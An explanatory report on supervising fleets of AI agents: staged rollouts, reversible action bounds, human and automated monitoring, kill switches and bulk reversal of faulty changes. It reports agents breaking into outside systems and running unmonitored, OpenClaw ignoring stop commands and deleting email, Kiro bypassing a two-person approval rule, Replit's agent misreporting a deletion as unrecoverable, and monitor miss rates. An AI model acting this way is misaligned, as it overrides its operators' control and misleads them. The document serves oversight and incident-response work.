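Google introduced its change in stages, but the fault still reached every region at once. Service Control, the system that checks whether requests to Google Cloud are within customers' quotas, received new code on May 29, 2025. Engineers installed the code region by region, according to Google's incident report, which the booking-software company Ventrata reproduces on its status page. The faulty part never ran during that process because it needed a certain kind of policy change to trigger it.

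The policy change came on June 12 and contained blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, according to the report quoted by Willison (2025). In each region the new code tried to read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again. The two quiet weeks had provided no evidence about that code because it had not handled any cases. Knight's staged installation in 2012 had the same weakness.

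Google's engineers began work within two minutes and found the cause within ten, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*. They had already built an off switch, which was ready about 25 minutes after the outage began and in place everywhere within 40. The outage still lasted about three hours, according to ilert, a company that sells incident-response software. Most regions recovered within two hours, but one large region took longer because of the load from systems retrying failed requests. Agents with a backlog can create the same kind of surge after a pause, so they should also restart in stages.

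According to Google's report, the new code lacked a feature flag, a setting that turns on new code separately from installing it. With a flag, engineers could have switched on the new check in one region and tested it there with a policy change. An operator can likewise give the first group of agents rare but important cases, such as a refund in a foreign currency, an empty field or a customer with two accounts. The count of clean actions should include only those that exercised the new behavior. Operators should also stage the release of data that agents read. Releasing a supplier's file to two of the shop's twenty instances first would have limited the wrong prices to a tenth of the catalogue's updates.

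The outage also shows a risk of speed limits, since the system that failed enforces them. If every agent action has to pass a single counter, a fault in the counter stops them all. Google said afterwards that it would let requests through when such a check fails, which suits requests for data. An operator of agents could do the same for actions that change nothing and block the rest until the counter works again.

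### Limits authorised in advance

Speed limits, pauses and staged starts apply equally to all of an agent's actions unless the operator separates those actions into groups. Ghanem proposes grouping them by whether someone can undo them. An accountable person decides beforehand which actions agents may take on their own and within what bounds. Everything within these bounds must be reversible on a timescale the organization can tolerate. Agents take these actions at full speed, and people check a sample afterwards. Actions outside the bounds need approval, and if they can't wait for it, agents may not take them.

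In Ghanem's computer security examples, software may block a suspicious source of traffic by itself if the block expires automatically. It may disconnect a live server only if staff have tested an automatic way to restore it. A person approves every change to the code that controls logins. Besides reversibility, Ghanem considers how much harm a wrong action would do, how quickly someone must decide, whether an independent check exists and whether an attacker could influence what the agent sees.

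An operator that has measured its delays can turn "tolerable" into a test. An action is within the bounds if the 95th percentile of L, plus the time it takes to reverse the action, is shorter than W. In the shop, a price change fails by day because the delay and the restoration together take up the full two hours. It would pass if a script could restore the prices in five minutes. At night it would fail even with the script, because the parcels leave before staff arrive, so whether an action is within the bounds can depend on the time of day.

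The bounds also need to limit the total number of changes, because staff who can easily reverse one wrong price may not be able to reverse 9,000 in time. Ghanem's definition concerns the kind of action, so an operator who adopts it should add a combined speed limit based on how many changes the staff or their scripts can reverse in time.

The speed this preserves depends on the share of actions that fall outside the bounds. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds for each can approve two a minute. With 1,000 updates a minute and 2 percent of them outside the bounds, the company needs ten reviewers around the clock, or its agents will spend most of their time waiting. At 0.2 percent it needs one. The share may be large at first, since an operator could exactly restore the effects of only two tools in Waghmare and Sufi's review. Agents will be able to do little besides reading unless tolerable actions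 include those that someone can make up for at a modest cost, such as a wrong refund. Holding periods can bring other actions within the bounds.

Slowing agents down delays useful work and can reduce safety, because an attacker gains from every minute that a defensive action waits. In the final of a 2025 US government contest that barred human help, security programs found 54 of 63 planted software flaws, and the judges accepted repairs for 68 percent of those they found. Such work on isolated copies of software can run at full speed with little risk. Ghanem also predicts that when there are many actions, checking a sample within well-chosen bounds catches more errors than asking people to approve every action. Ghanem presents this as a hypothesis for others to test, and the paper reports no experiment.

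Operators will want to widen the bounds as agents prove reliable, or for a busy week. Ghanem would have a person, never an agent, make each change and record it under their own name. FINRA's experience with brokers suggests adding an end date, because it warns about temporary limit increases that are never reversed.

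## Dividing the watching between people and automated monitors

Even when agents operate within well-chosen bounds, people have to approve some of their actions and check a sample of the rest. How well they do this depends on how many agents each person has to watch.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers faced this question when one operator had to control several robots. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich called the number of robots one person can handle the fan-out. They estimated it from the neglect time, which is how long a robot can work alone before it does too badly, and the interaction time, which is how long a person needs to check it and set it going again:

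Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot can work alone for 20 minutes and each check takes 5, the operator can check four other robots in the meantime, so the fan-out is five.

For agents, the undo window limits the neglect time. The shop can undo a price change for two hours during the day, and restoring the prices takes 75 minutes, so a check has to find a mistake and finish within 45 minutes of it. If a check takes 3 minutes, each instance can run alone for 42, and one person can supervise 42 ÷ 3 + 1 = 15 of the shop's 20 instances. Each instance changes 450 prices in 45 minutes, so a three-minute check allows 0.4 seconds per change. The supervisor can look for a pattern or read a few changes closely, but can't examine them all.

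The same calculation also gives the time each agent goes unchecked for a given number of agents. Over a tenth of OpenAI's researchers run at least 16 agents at once. If a check takes two minutes, a researcher with 16 agents has to leave each one unchecked for 30 minutes at a time. At Anthropic's average of one decision every 80 seconds, an agent makes more than 20 decisions in that time.

Fan-out is an upper limit, because it leaves the supervisor no spare time. If one check runs long, it delays all the others. The supervisor also has to remember what each agent was doing. If that adds two minutes to each check in the shop, the fan-out falls from 15 to 9.

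### Attention over a long shift

People miss more signals the longer they keep watch. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators overlooked signals late in their shifts. He had servicemen watch a pointer that moved around a plain dial in equal steps, and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour, and did not recover during the two-hour test.

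People who supervise agents also watch a monotonous stream for rare signals. Coding agents often show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve a command before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated monitor, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

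The monitor missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of them, or 5 percent, which is well under half their overall rate. Adding a person to the monitor would therefore have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. The commands that were hard for the monitor to catch were apparently hard for people too.

Anthropic sells the product and published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so people guarding their own database would probably do better. Part of the decline may also reflect which testers saw the most prompts, since those who clicked fastest would have reached 50 soonest.

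Anthropic found that in ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of permission prompts, though most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. They reject 39 percent of the whole plans that agents present. Many of those rejections must be about preference rather than danger, but the difference suggests that people think harder about a few large questions than about many small ones.

Users change how they supervise as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and that share exceeds 40 percent after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise, from about 5 percent of the agent's steps to about 9 percent. Anthropic explains that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when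 something goes wrong. This strategy is reasonable when a mistake stays reversible for a while. The figures don't show how many interruptions came in time, and nobody could have interrupted the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

### How supervising agents can weaken the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues argue that, beyond the problem of boredom, using agents wears away the abilities needed to supervise them. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". The more work a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator must still take over in the rare, difficult cases the machine can't handle.

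A user working with agents has to pursue a goal while approving steps, judging their accuracy and foreseeing their consequences. People under this load fall back on shortcuts. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents, for example, treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. People also tend to accept a recommendation they see before forming their own view. In an Anthropic trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, participants chose the option their agent had been secretly instructed to favor in 86 percent of cases, though this figure alone doesn't show how often they would have chosen it anyway.

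Mitchell and colleagues add that poor supervision can feed back into the agents. Developers often train models on users' approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training can reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, making the next model's mistakes harder to spot.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Researchers have documented for decades that people trust automated systems too much. The evidence that AI causes a lasting loss of skill is newer, and much of it comes from people writing or making decisions with chatbots and from programmers' accounts of their own experience. Mitchell and colleagues ran no new experiment. They cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but describe it as initial evidence.

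Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize partway through a long plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Anthropic's data partly support the objection, since experienced users have adapted by interrupting more often. But these users have also stopped approving individual steps, which worries Mitchell and colleagues.

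Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and logs help, but doubt that these will solve the problem, because users seldom read explanations closely and a wrong explanation can mislead them.

Their remedies aim at fewer and better-prepared decisions:

- Reviewers write down their own decision before they see the agent's.
- The agent finishes a unit of work and presents all its changes together.
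- Supervisors take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI.
- The person who approves an action is not the one who benefits from it.
- Managers watch for signs of fading attention, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers in this way is workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance. Some of the other measures slow each check, and doubling the shop's three-minute check would cut the fan-out from 15 to 7. A company that wants attentive supervisors has to give each one fewer agents, hire more supervisors or leave most of the watching to programs.

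### What automated monitors pass on to people

AI developers have left most of the watching to automated monitors. OpenAI's monitors read an internal coding agent's run within about 30 minutes after it ends. Pistillo and colleagues infer from figures OpenAI published in March 2026 that between one run in 100,000 and one in 10,000 is passed on to a person for review.

Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent did) a week. That is one or two in every thousand, so the monitors must process 50 to 100 million. Other AI systems filter and summarize the flagged transcripts, and people review about 50 a week, which is about one in 2,000 of those flagged and at most one in a million overall. At ten minutes each, reading all the flagged transcripts would take more than 400 full-time staff.

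These figures leave out some activity. Anthropic's estimate covers only its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI says it monitors its leading models in "most" settings. Pistillo and colleagues also note that OpenAI's agents have started runs with monitoring disabled. An operator should therefore count unmonitored runs as well as flags.

### False alarms and the review queue

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when real problems are rare. Suppose that monitors read 50 million transcripts a week and 50 of them contain a serious problem, so the base rate, the share of transcripts with a real problem, is one in a million. The first monitor catches 90 percent of the problems and wrongly flags 0.2 percent of the harmless transcripts, which gives 45 real problems and about 100,000 false alarms. Two further filters each keep 90 percent of the real problems and 1 percent of the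 false alarms, leaving about 36 real problems and 10 false alarms.

| | Harmless transcripts | Serious problems | Share that are serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before monitoring | 50 million | 50 | 0.0001 percent |
| After the first monitor | 100,000 | 45 | 0.045 percent |
| After the second filter | 1,000 | About 41 | 4 percent |
| After the third filter | 10 | About 36 | 78 percent |

Someone who read 50 random flags from the first monitor would have about a 2 percent chance of finding a real problem. After the third filter, most of the 46 remaining transcripts are serious, and a team that reads 50 a week can handle them. But the filters have also removed about 14 serious cases that no person has seen. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the filters err independently. Monitors can make the same mistakes, so the next monitor would often flag a harmless transcript that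 the first had flagged, and more false alarms would reach people.

Real base rates can be far lower. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. The search relied on an AI agent and overlooked some transcripts of runs that had internet access. Anthropic says its staff found these in August while gathering records for METR, and one contained a fourth break-in that had gone unnoticed since January. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for a second stage and found the same four incidents, or one for every 2.3 million flagged.

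A monitor can be too inaccurate for people to review its flags one by one and still be useful for measuring a rate. The billing company's mediocre monitor, which catches 60 percent of wrong updates and flags 2 percent of correct ones, raises about 26 flags a minute on a normal day, of which 20 are false. At 30 seconds per flag, the company would need 13 reviewers on duty at all times. But a program that only counts the flags detects the faulty instruction in under two minutes. It makes sense for the program to track the flag rate while people review a sample of the flags.

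#### Why spare time matters

Reviewers who are nearly always busy can't respond quickly. Suppose that flags arrive at random moments and one reviewer needs ten minutes on average for each, with some taking much longer. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts:

Average wait = average review time × share of time busy ÷ share of time free

| Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait |
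|---|---|
| 50 percent | 10 minutes |
| 80 percent | 40 minutes |
| 90 percent | 90 minutes |
| 95 percent | More than 3 hours |

If a wrong update becomes irreversible after an hour, a reviewer who is busy 90 percent of the time will start too late on a typical flag. The ten-minute wait in the top row is possible because the reviewer is idle half the day, which a manager might see as waste.

The formula describes ordinary days, but a serious incident produces a burst of flags, like the 5,000 in the example from Pistillo and colleagues. A team clearing 50 a week would need 100 weeks to get through them, even if no new flags arrived. If 50 new flags arrive each week and the team clears 60, the backlog shrinks by only ten a week and lasts almost ten years.

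A reviewer facing a burst of 5,000 flags should check ten at random instead of reading them in order, since many of the flags probably share a cause. If all ten are real, the reviewer can be 95 percent confident that at least 74 percent of the 5,000 are real, which is enough to stop the agents before sorting through the rest. This works only if someone has the authority to stop the agents based on a sample.

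### Reporting afterwards or holding the action

Some monitors read what an agent has already done and report it. Others check each action before it runs, as Anthropic's auto mode does.

| | Reports afterwards | Holds the action |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The agent continues until someone responds to the report | None for the actions it blocks |
| Cost of normal work | Computing time, but the agent doesn't wait | Computing time, and every checked action waits |
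| Cost of a false alarm | A reviewer's time | Useful work delayed or lost |
| Coverage | The whole run, including patterns over many steps | One action, with what led up to it |

The difference in delay matters most for actions that nobody can undo. In a long session at Anthropic, an agent tried to end processes in about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors during training jobs. According to Anthropic, auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A monitor that read the transcript half an hour later could have reported the loss but not prevented it.

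Holding actions for checks slows a fast agent proportionally more than a slow one. If each check takes two seconds, an agent that acts every 80 seconds takes 2.5 percent longer, but one of the shop's price instances, which makes a change every six seconds, takes a third longer.

A holding monitor also needs a higher threshold for flagging actions. Anthropic's agents make about a billion decisions a month. If their monitor blocked 0.2 percent of harmless ones, the error rate in the example above, it would wrongly stop about two million. It blocked about 21,000 in August. Blocking so few limits disruption but must let some harmful actions through. Willison points out that the monitor missed 11 percent of dangerous commands in the trial with paid testers, though he still considers it better than constantly asking people to approve actions. When Apollo Research inserted attacks into records of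 real coding work, improvements to the monitor cut its miss rate from 12 to 7 percent. Apollo designed those attacks to find weaknesses, so the rate is weak evidence of how often the monitor misses ordinary mistakes.

An agent keeps running after a monitor blocks one of its actions. It may find a safer method, as intended, or keep trying to reach the same result. Pistillo and colleagues note that a monitor could block more aggressively, though this would probably slow the work. Anthropic's coding agent goes back to asking its user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, which only helps if the user is there to answer.

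Anthropic uses both kinds of monitor because each covers a weakness of the other. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that after Anthropic's models broke into outside systems, the company extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading models. An operator with less money could hold only the hard-to-undo actions for review and use a monitor that only reports problems for the rest.

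Isolating the agent can reduce the need for both human and automated monitoring. An agent in a sandbox, a closed environment, can't reach anything valuable, so it needs few approvals. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approach high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new ability the agent needs.

### Who should be able to stop an agent

People disagree about whether a person must be able to intervene in each run. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires this for high-risk AI systems, which providers must design so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to notice anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to trust the system too much, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

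Article 14 does not yet apply. High-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that they will now start on December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Many agents will remain outside Article 14 even then. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, but a customer-service agent only if it contributes to decisions such as credit or insurance. The shop's price agents would probably not be high-risk, even if they got many prices wrong.

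Scholars doubt that such a duty can work at the speed of agents. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed policies of this kind and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require, and that the policies can make a faulty system look acceptable. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they can realistically do it at each decision. Nannini and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents by early 2026, and that the technical standards for human oversight were still drafts. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behavior changes over time in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

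A stop button is little use to someone who takes 45 minutes to learn that something is wrong. But Article 14 says oversight should suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a company might argue that an automatic pause is enough if people set its threshold and control the restart. Regulators have not yet settled this.

The evidence on speed better supports having automated monitors stop agents while people write the rules. Auto mode caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, and its performance did not decline during long sessions. But people can be as careless with rules as with approvals. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 nearly half of the active users of the command-line version of its coding agent had written rules that let it run practically any command. The person who writes the rules should therefore not be the one in a hurry to finish the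 work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

That recommendation is compatible with the testers' poor results, because they had to pick out one bad command from a long series. A rested specialist who reviews one database deletion a day, and can refuse it without missing a deadline, has a much easier task. Whether a person should be involved therefore depends on how many such decisions there are and how long they can wait.

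Sometimes neither a person nor a program can catch a mistake in time, and some researchers want to rule out whole classes of agents for that reason. Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* is milder, treating autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from how capable the agent is. Green would require institutions to show that their oversight works before they use a system. Anthropic applied a similar rule to part of its own work in August 2026, when it kept some high-risk training environments paused until people had reviewed them, and others until it had a better monitor.

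Without agents, customers wait longer and staff do the work by hand. An operator can reduce the delays and manual work by deciding separately for each action and time of day whether to use agents. The shop, for example, will accept at most ten wrong emails in one incident. If a shared fault began at midnight, the shop's agents would write 1,600 wrong emails before staff arrived. A monitor that held back 90 percent of them would still let 160 through, and if it didn't detect the fault, it could let through all 1,600. On those figures, the agents should not send emails in their own words at night.

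## Stopping many agents and reversing their changes

When an alarm turns out to be real, the operator has to stop new actions, preserve the logs, find every change with the same cause, reverse those changes and check the result, in that order. Agents still running can overwrite corrections, and corrections can overwrite the evidence of what went wrong. An operator who starts reversing changes before knowing the cause will fix only the errors people have complained about. When the billing company stops its 1,000 instances, 3,000 wrong updates are still reversible. It also has a deadline, because 50 of those updates become invoices every minute.

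### Stopping new actions

Telling an agent to stop may not stop it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation, and in the process it lost her instruction to wait. It began deleting messages in bulk. Commands to stop from her phone had no effect, so she ran to the computer that hosted the agent and ended its processes.

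Reports disagree about the damage. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon write that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt. The lost instruction doesn't explain why the later stop commands failed. They may have been queued behind the deletions, or the model may have read them and carried on. Afterwards the agent apologized and saved a rule to ask for approval first, but that rule, like the lost instruction, is text that the model has to read and follow.

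In the incidents that Wang and colleagues studied, users who regained control generally did so through a different channel from the one they used to give instructions. When a German man's Alexa speaker started playing loud music at 2 a.m., he couldn't silence it from his phone, and it stopped only when police entered his home and unplugged it. An agent weighs a prohibition in its prompt against other requests, so it may not comply. Even if each of 1,000 instances obeys a stop message 99 percent of the time, about ten will keep working.

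A stop should therefore act on things the model doesn't control:

1. Block all changes at the system that every agent action passes through. This affects every instance at once and keeps the instances' working memory for the investigation.
2. Withdraw the agents' credentials, in case some of them have another route.
3. Freeze the queues of actions that agents have already requested.
4. End the agents' processes, including those of any agents they started, and cancel the jobs they scheduled.

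Withdrawing credentials is harder when an agent is using a person's. Wang and colleagues report that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro, working with an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Revoking the credentials of such an agent also locks out the engineer, who may be needed for the repair.

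Queued instructions are easy to forget because they have not run yet. In another of the incidents, an attacker reached a trading agent's control panel and tricked the agent into moving funds. Nobody saw the queued instructions until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency had left the wallet.

If some agents or jobs are still running, the receiving systems' logs will show new changes after the stop. The operator has to keep watching the logs for as long as the longest interval between runs of any scheduled job, because a forgotten nightly job won't appear in them until it runs.

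#### A bot that nobody could do without

In early 2018 an Australian telecommunications company put a bot in charge of all its network faults. The bot could fix a fault remotely, send a technician or pass the case to staff, and it sent far too many technicians. According to the original account, *A Lesson Worth $11 Million* (2020) in the AI Incident Database, the bot handled either every fault or none, so switching it off would have sent all the work to staff the company had already let go. The company kept it running during a repair project that took more than a year, and allegedly wasted about $11 million. The account's author claims to have seen the events up close but doesn't name the company. Wang and colleagues instead describe the bot as carrying on despite staff attempts to stop it, which would resemble the OpenClaw case.

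A kill switch would not have solved this problem, because nobody was left to do the work. A switch that stopped the agents only from sending technicians might have helped, since only the doubtful cases would then have gone to the remaining staff. An operator that can't work without its agents for an hour in a drill can't stop them in an emergency either.

The billing company should apply the same thinking to the program that sends its invoices. That program isn't an agent and has made no mistake, but once it sends an invoice, the time to undo an error in it is over. Pausing the program preserves that time, but delays 57,000 correct invoices from the last hour along with the 3,000 wrong ones. If the company can't pause it, it has to fix each wrong invoice before the program sends it.

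### Preserving the logs

To reverse a change, staff need to know the old value, the new value, the time of the change, the instance that made it and the version of that instance's instructions. Few agent systems keep such records for this purpose. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to reverse what an agent had done. Most of the difficulty is in reversing effects outside the agent, such as payments, which are harder to undo than an entry in its memory.

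Evidence can disappear during the response. Ending a process erases whatever the agent hadn't saved, and old log entries may expire on schedule. If staff restore the database that holds the log from a backup, they also lose the entries made since the backup. Staff can check for gaps by comparing counts. If the account system registered 168,000 updates during the incident and the agents' logs contain only 167,000, a thousand updates are still unexplained.

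Copying everything before starting the repair is too slow here, because 500 reversal windows would close during the ten minutes of copying. Staff can instead save the last hour's records first and copy the rest while the repair runs.

### Finding every change with the same cause

The simplest search selects everything the agents did in the last hour. It would catch all 3,000 reversible errors, but reversing everything it selects would also remove 57,000 correct updates. A narrower search selects only the updates that used the faulty instruction and involved the kind of account for which that instruction causes errors.

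A narrow search can miss errors, so staff should also check updates that it left out. Even if 300 checks find no error, as many as 570 of the 57,000 updates (1 percent) could plausibly still have the fault. Showing that fewer than 30 remain takes about 5,700 error-free checks, so a program should do them.

The search must also go back far enough to find where the errors began. Wang and colleagues at Villanova University reviewed failed runs in which other people had already marked the decisive mistake. In 37 of 88 runs, they placed the start of the trouble earlier than the label, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption. If the earliest records searched still contain errors, the search should start earlier. It also has to include other systems that copied the wrong values.

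### Reversing changes in bulk

At five minutes each, correcting 3,000 errors by hand takes 250 hours. To finish within the hour, the company would need 250 people working at once. The order of work matters as much as the speed:

| Repair | Errors reversed before the invoice goes out |
|---|---|
| Ten people by hand | 120 |
| A program, 50 a minute, newest first | 1,500 |
| A program, 50 a minute, oldest first, starting 15 minutes late | 2,250 |
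| A program, 50 a minute, oldest first, starting at once | 3,000 |

Working from the newest error backwards wastes half the effort, because after 30 minutes the program reaches errors whose windows have just closed.

Changes that depend on one another have to be undone in reverse order. Suppose one instance changes a customer's monthly charge from $100 to $120 and another then changes it to $130. Undoing the older change first sets the charge to $100, and undoing the newer one then sets it back to $120, which is wrong. Undoing the newer one first sets it to $120 and then to $100, the original charge.

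*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) uses this order. Its software logs an agent's actions and, when a task can no longer succeed, undoes them from newest to oldest without relying on the model to work out a recovery. On complex test problems, it was about 1.5 to 8 times more token-efficient, and faster. These results show how efficiently the method recovers more than how completely. The method also starts when a task fails, whereas the billing instances finished their tasks but got them wrong.

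The program can follow both orders if it treats each account as a unit. It reverses the changes within an account from newest to oldest, and it handles the accounts in order of their earliest deadline.

#### Legitimate work done since

People and other programs will have changed some of the same records after the agents did. Waghmare and Sufi tested how ordinary undo commands handle this. In Git, which stores successive versions of files, they had an agent save a version and then a colleague save another. The usual command for undoing the agent's version removed the colleague's version from the history and left the agent's in place.

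A conditional reversal avoids this. For the billing company, the program would set a charge back to $100 only if it is still the $120 that the agent wrote. In Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, such a command restored the record if nobody had changed it since, and otherwise left it alone. The tests were tiny and changes happened one after another, so they don't show what happens when someone edits a record during the reversal.

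A person has to handle the records that the program skips. If 2 percent of the 3,000 accounts have later changes to the same charge, that leaves 60 accounts, or five hours of work. Five people who start at once, taking the oldest records first, can finish in an hour.

#### Rewind, repair and replay

Aaron Brown and David Patterson at Berkeley built a more thorough answer for the people who run computer services. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, describe an email server with a program in front of it that logs each user's request before the server handles it. If an operator installs a faulty spam filter, recovery has three steps:

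1. Rewind: restore the whole server to a copy from before the mistake.
2. Repair: fix the filter.
3. Replay: run the logged requests again, so that mail that arrived in the meantime goes through the corrected filter.

The log records users' requests, such as deleting a message, rather than the resulting changes on the disk, because replaying those changes would bring the damage back. During replay, the software compares the results with what users saw the first time and puts an explanation in a user's mailbox if a message has vanished or changed. If a user deleted a message after reading it and the replayed message is different, the software can cancel the deletion and let the user decide. Brown and Patterson also held back final notices of failed delivery, typically for four hours, so that an operator could correct a faulty setting before senders reacted. They report that the prototype slowed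 the server only a little and could store days or weeks of requests on one disk.

The email server had mishandled correct requests, but in the billing case the agents' requests were themselves wrong, so replaying them would repeat the errors. The design lets operators remove or replace log entries before the replay, so they could drop the agents' updates, keep the customers' own changes and let corrected agents redo the work later. Restoring the agents themselves to an earlier state is often not enough. Wang and colleagues at Villanova judged that it would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs, while in 56 the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agents would have made the same mistake again.

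#### When the original is already out

The 5,400 invoices that have gone out need compensating actions, such as cancelling an unpaid invoice and sending a correct one, or refunding a customer who has paid too much. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a design for controlling agents. The design returns the agent to a saved state, then runs a compensating action for each outside effect since that point, if such an action exists.

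Compensation creates new irreversible actions. Like the original invoice, an apology with the wrong amount can't be recalled, so the company should send the first few dozen and check them before sending the rest. If a batch is interrupted, the restarted program may also pay the same refund twice. Ordinary software prevents this by giving each request a key and rejecting repeats. Wang and colleagues at Villanova point out that an agent writes its request afresh each time, so a key derived from the request may not match. Deriving the key from the invoice number avoids this.

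### Using agents for the repair

Agents can repair errors as fast as they were made. If an instance needs five minutes per error, as a person does, 250 instances can fix 50 errors a minute, and the company already has 1,000 instances. Agents can also handle cases that a simple program can't, such as an account where a later note from staff explains why the charge changed. Even if they got 5 percent of the repairs wrong, 250 instances would correct 2,850 errors in an hour, compared with 120 for ten people.

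That comparison assumes that mistakes are independent. Repair agents that use the same model, instructions or data as the agents that caused the damage can repeat the error in every record. Knight Capital's engineers spread a fault to every server by trying to remove it, and agents could do the same faster.

An agent may also misjudge what has happened. Vanlightly's essay *Remediation* describes two cases from 2025. In one, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database and told the owner that the data couldn't be restored. He tried anyway and got it back. In the other, a user asked Google's Gemini command-line agent to move files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent treated it as a success, and its attempts to move the files there destroyed them. When the user asked it to undo the move, it looked for the files in the nonexistent folder.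 Vanlightly concludes that the failures that cause such damage also make an agent less able to repair it.

The Villanova study supports that concern, though only for sandboxed tasks that ended in failure. No response fully removed the error, and the agents typically made a new plan that kept the false belief behind the old one. Neither this study nor the two anecdotes measures how often fresh agents, given a correct diagnosis, would repair thousands of records properly, and there seems to be no published figure.

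It would be safer for the billing company to have an ordinary program restore old values from the log, with the conditional check, and to use agents only on the accounts the program skips. These agents should run on a different model with newly written instructions, and propose changes for a person or program to apply. If agents have to do most of the work, starting with the oldest errors also lets staff inspect the first few minutes of repairs while little is at stake. Those errors are about to become wrong invoices anyway, so a bad repair does little extra harm unless it produces a much worse invoice.

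### Checking the result

The Gemini agent checked its work by listing the old folder, found it empty and declared the move complete without looking at whether the files had arrived anywhere. A useful check tests both that the error is gone and that later work is still there. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a database table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table destroyed the new row, but a check that only compared the database with its earlier state would have passed because the two matched exactly.

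Each of the 8,400 wrong updates should also appear exactly once, as reversed, compensated or waiting for a person. A lower total means that some errors are missing, and a higher one suggests that some customers have received two refunds. Staff can then check a random sample of the reversed accounts against the supplier's contract or the customer's order, rather than the repair program's own report. If all 300 accounts in a sample are correct, probably fewer than 30 of the 3,000 are still wrong.
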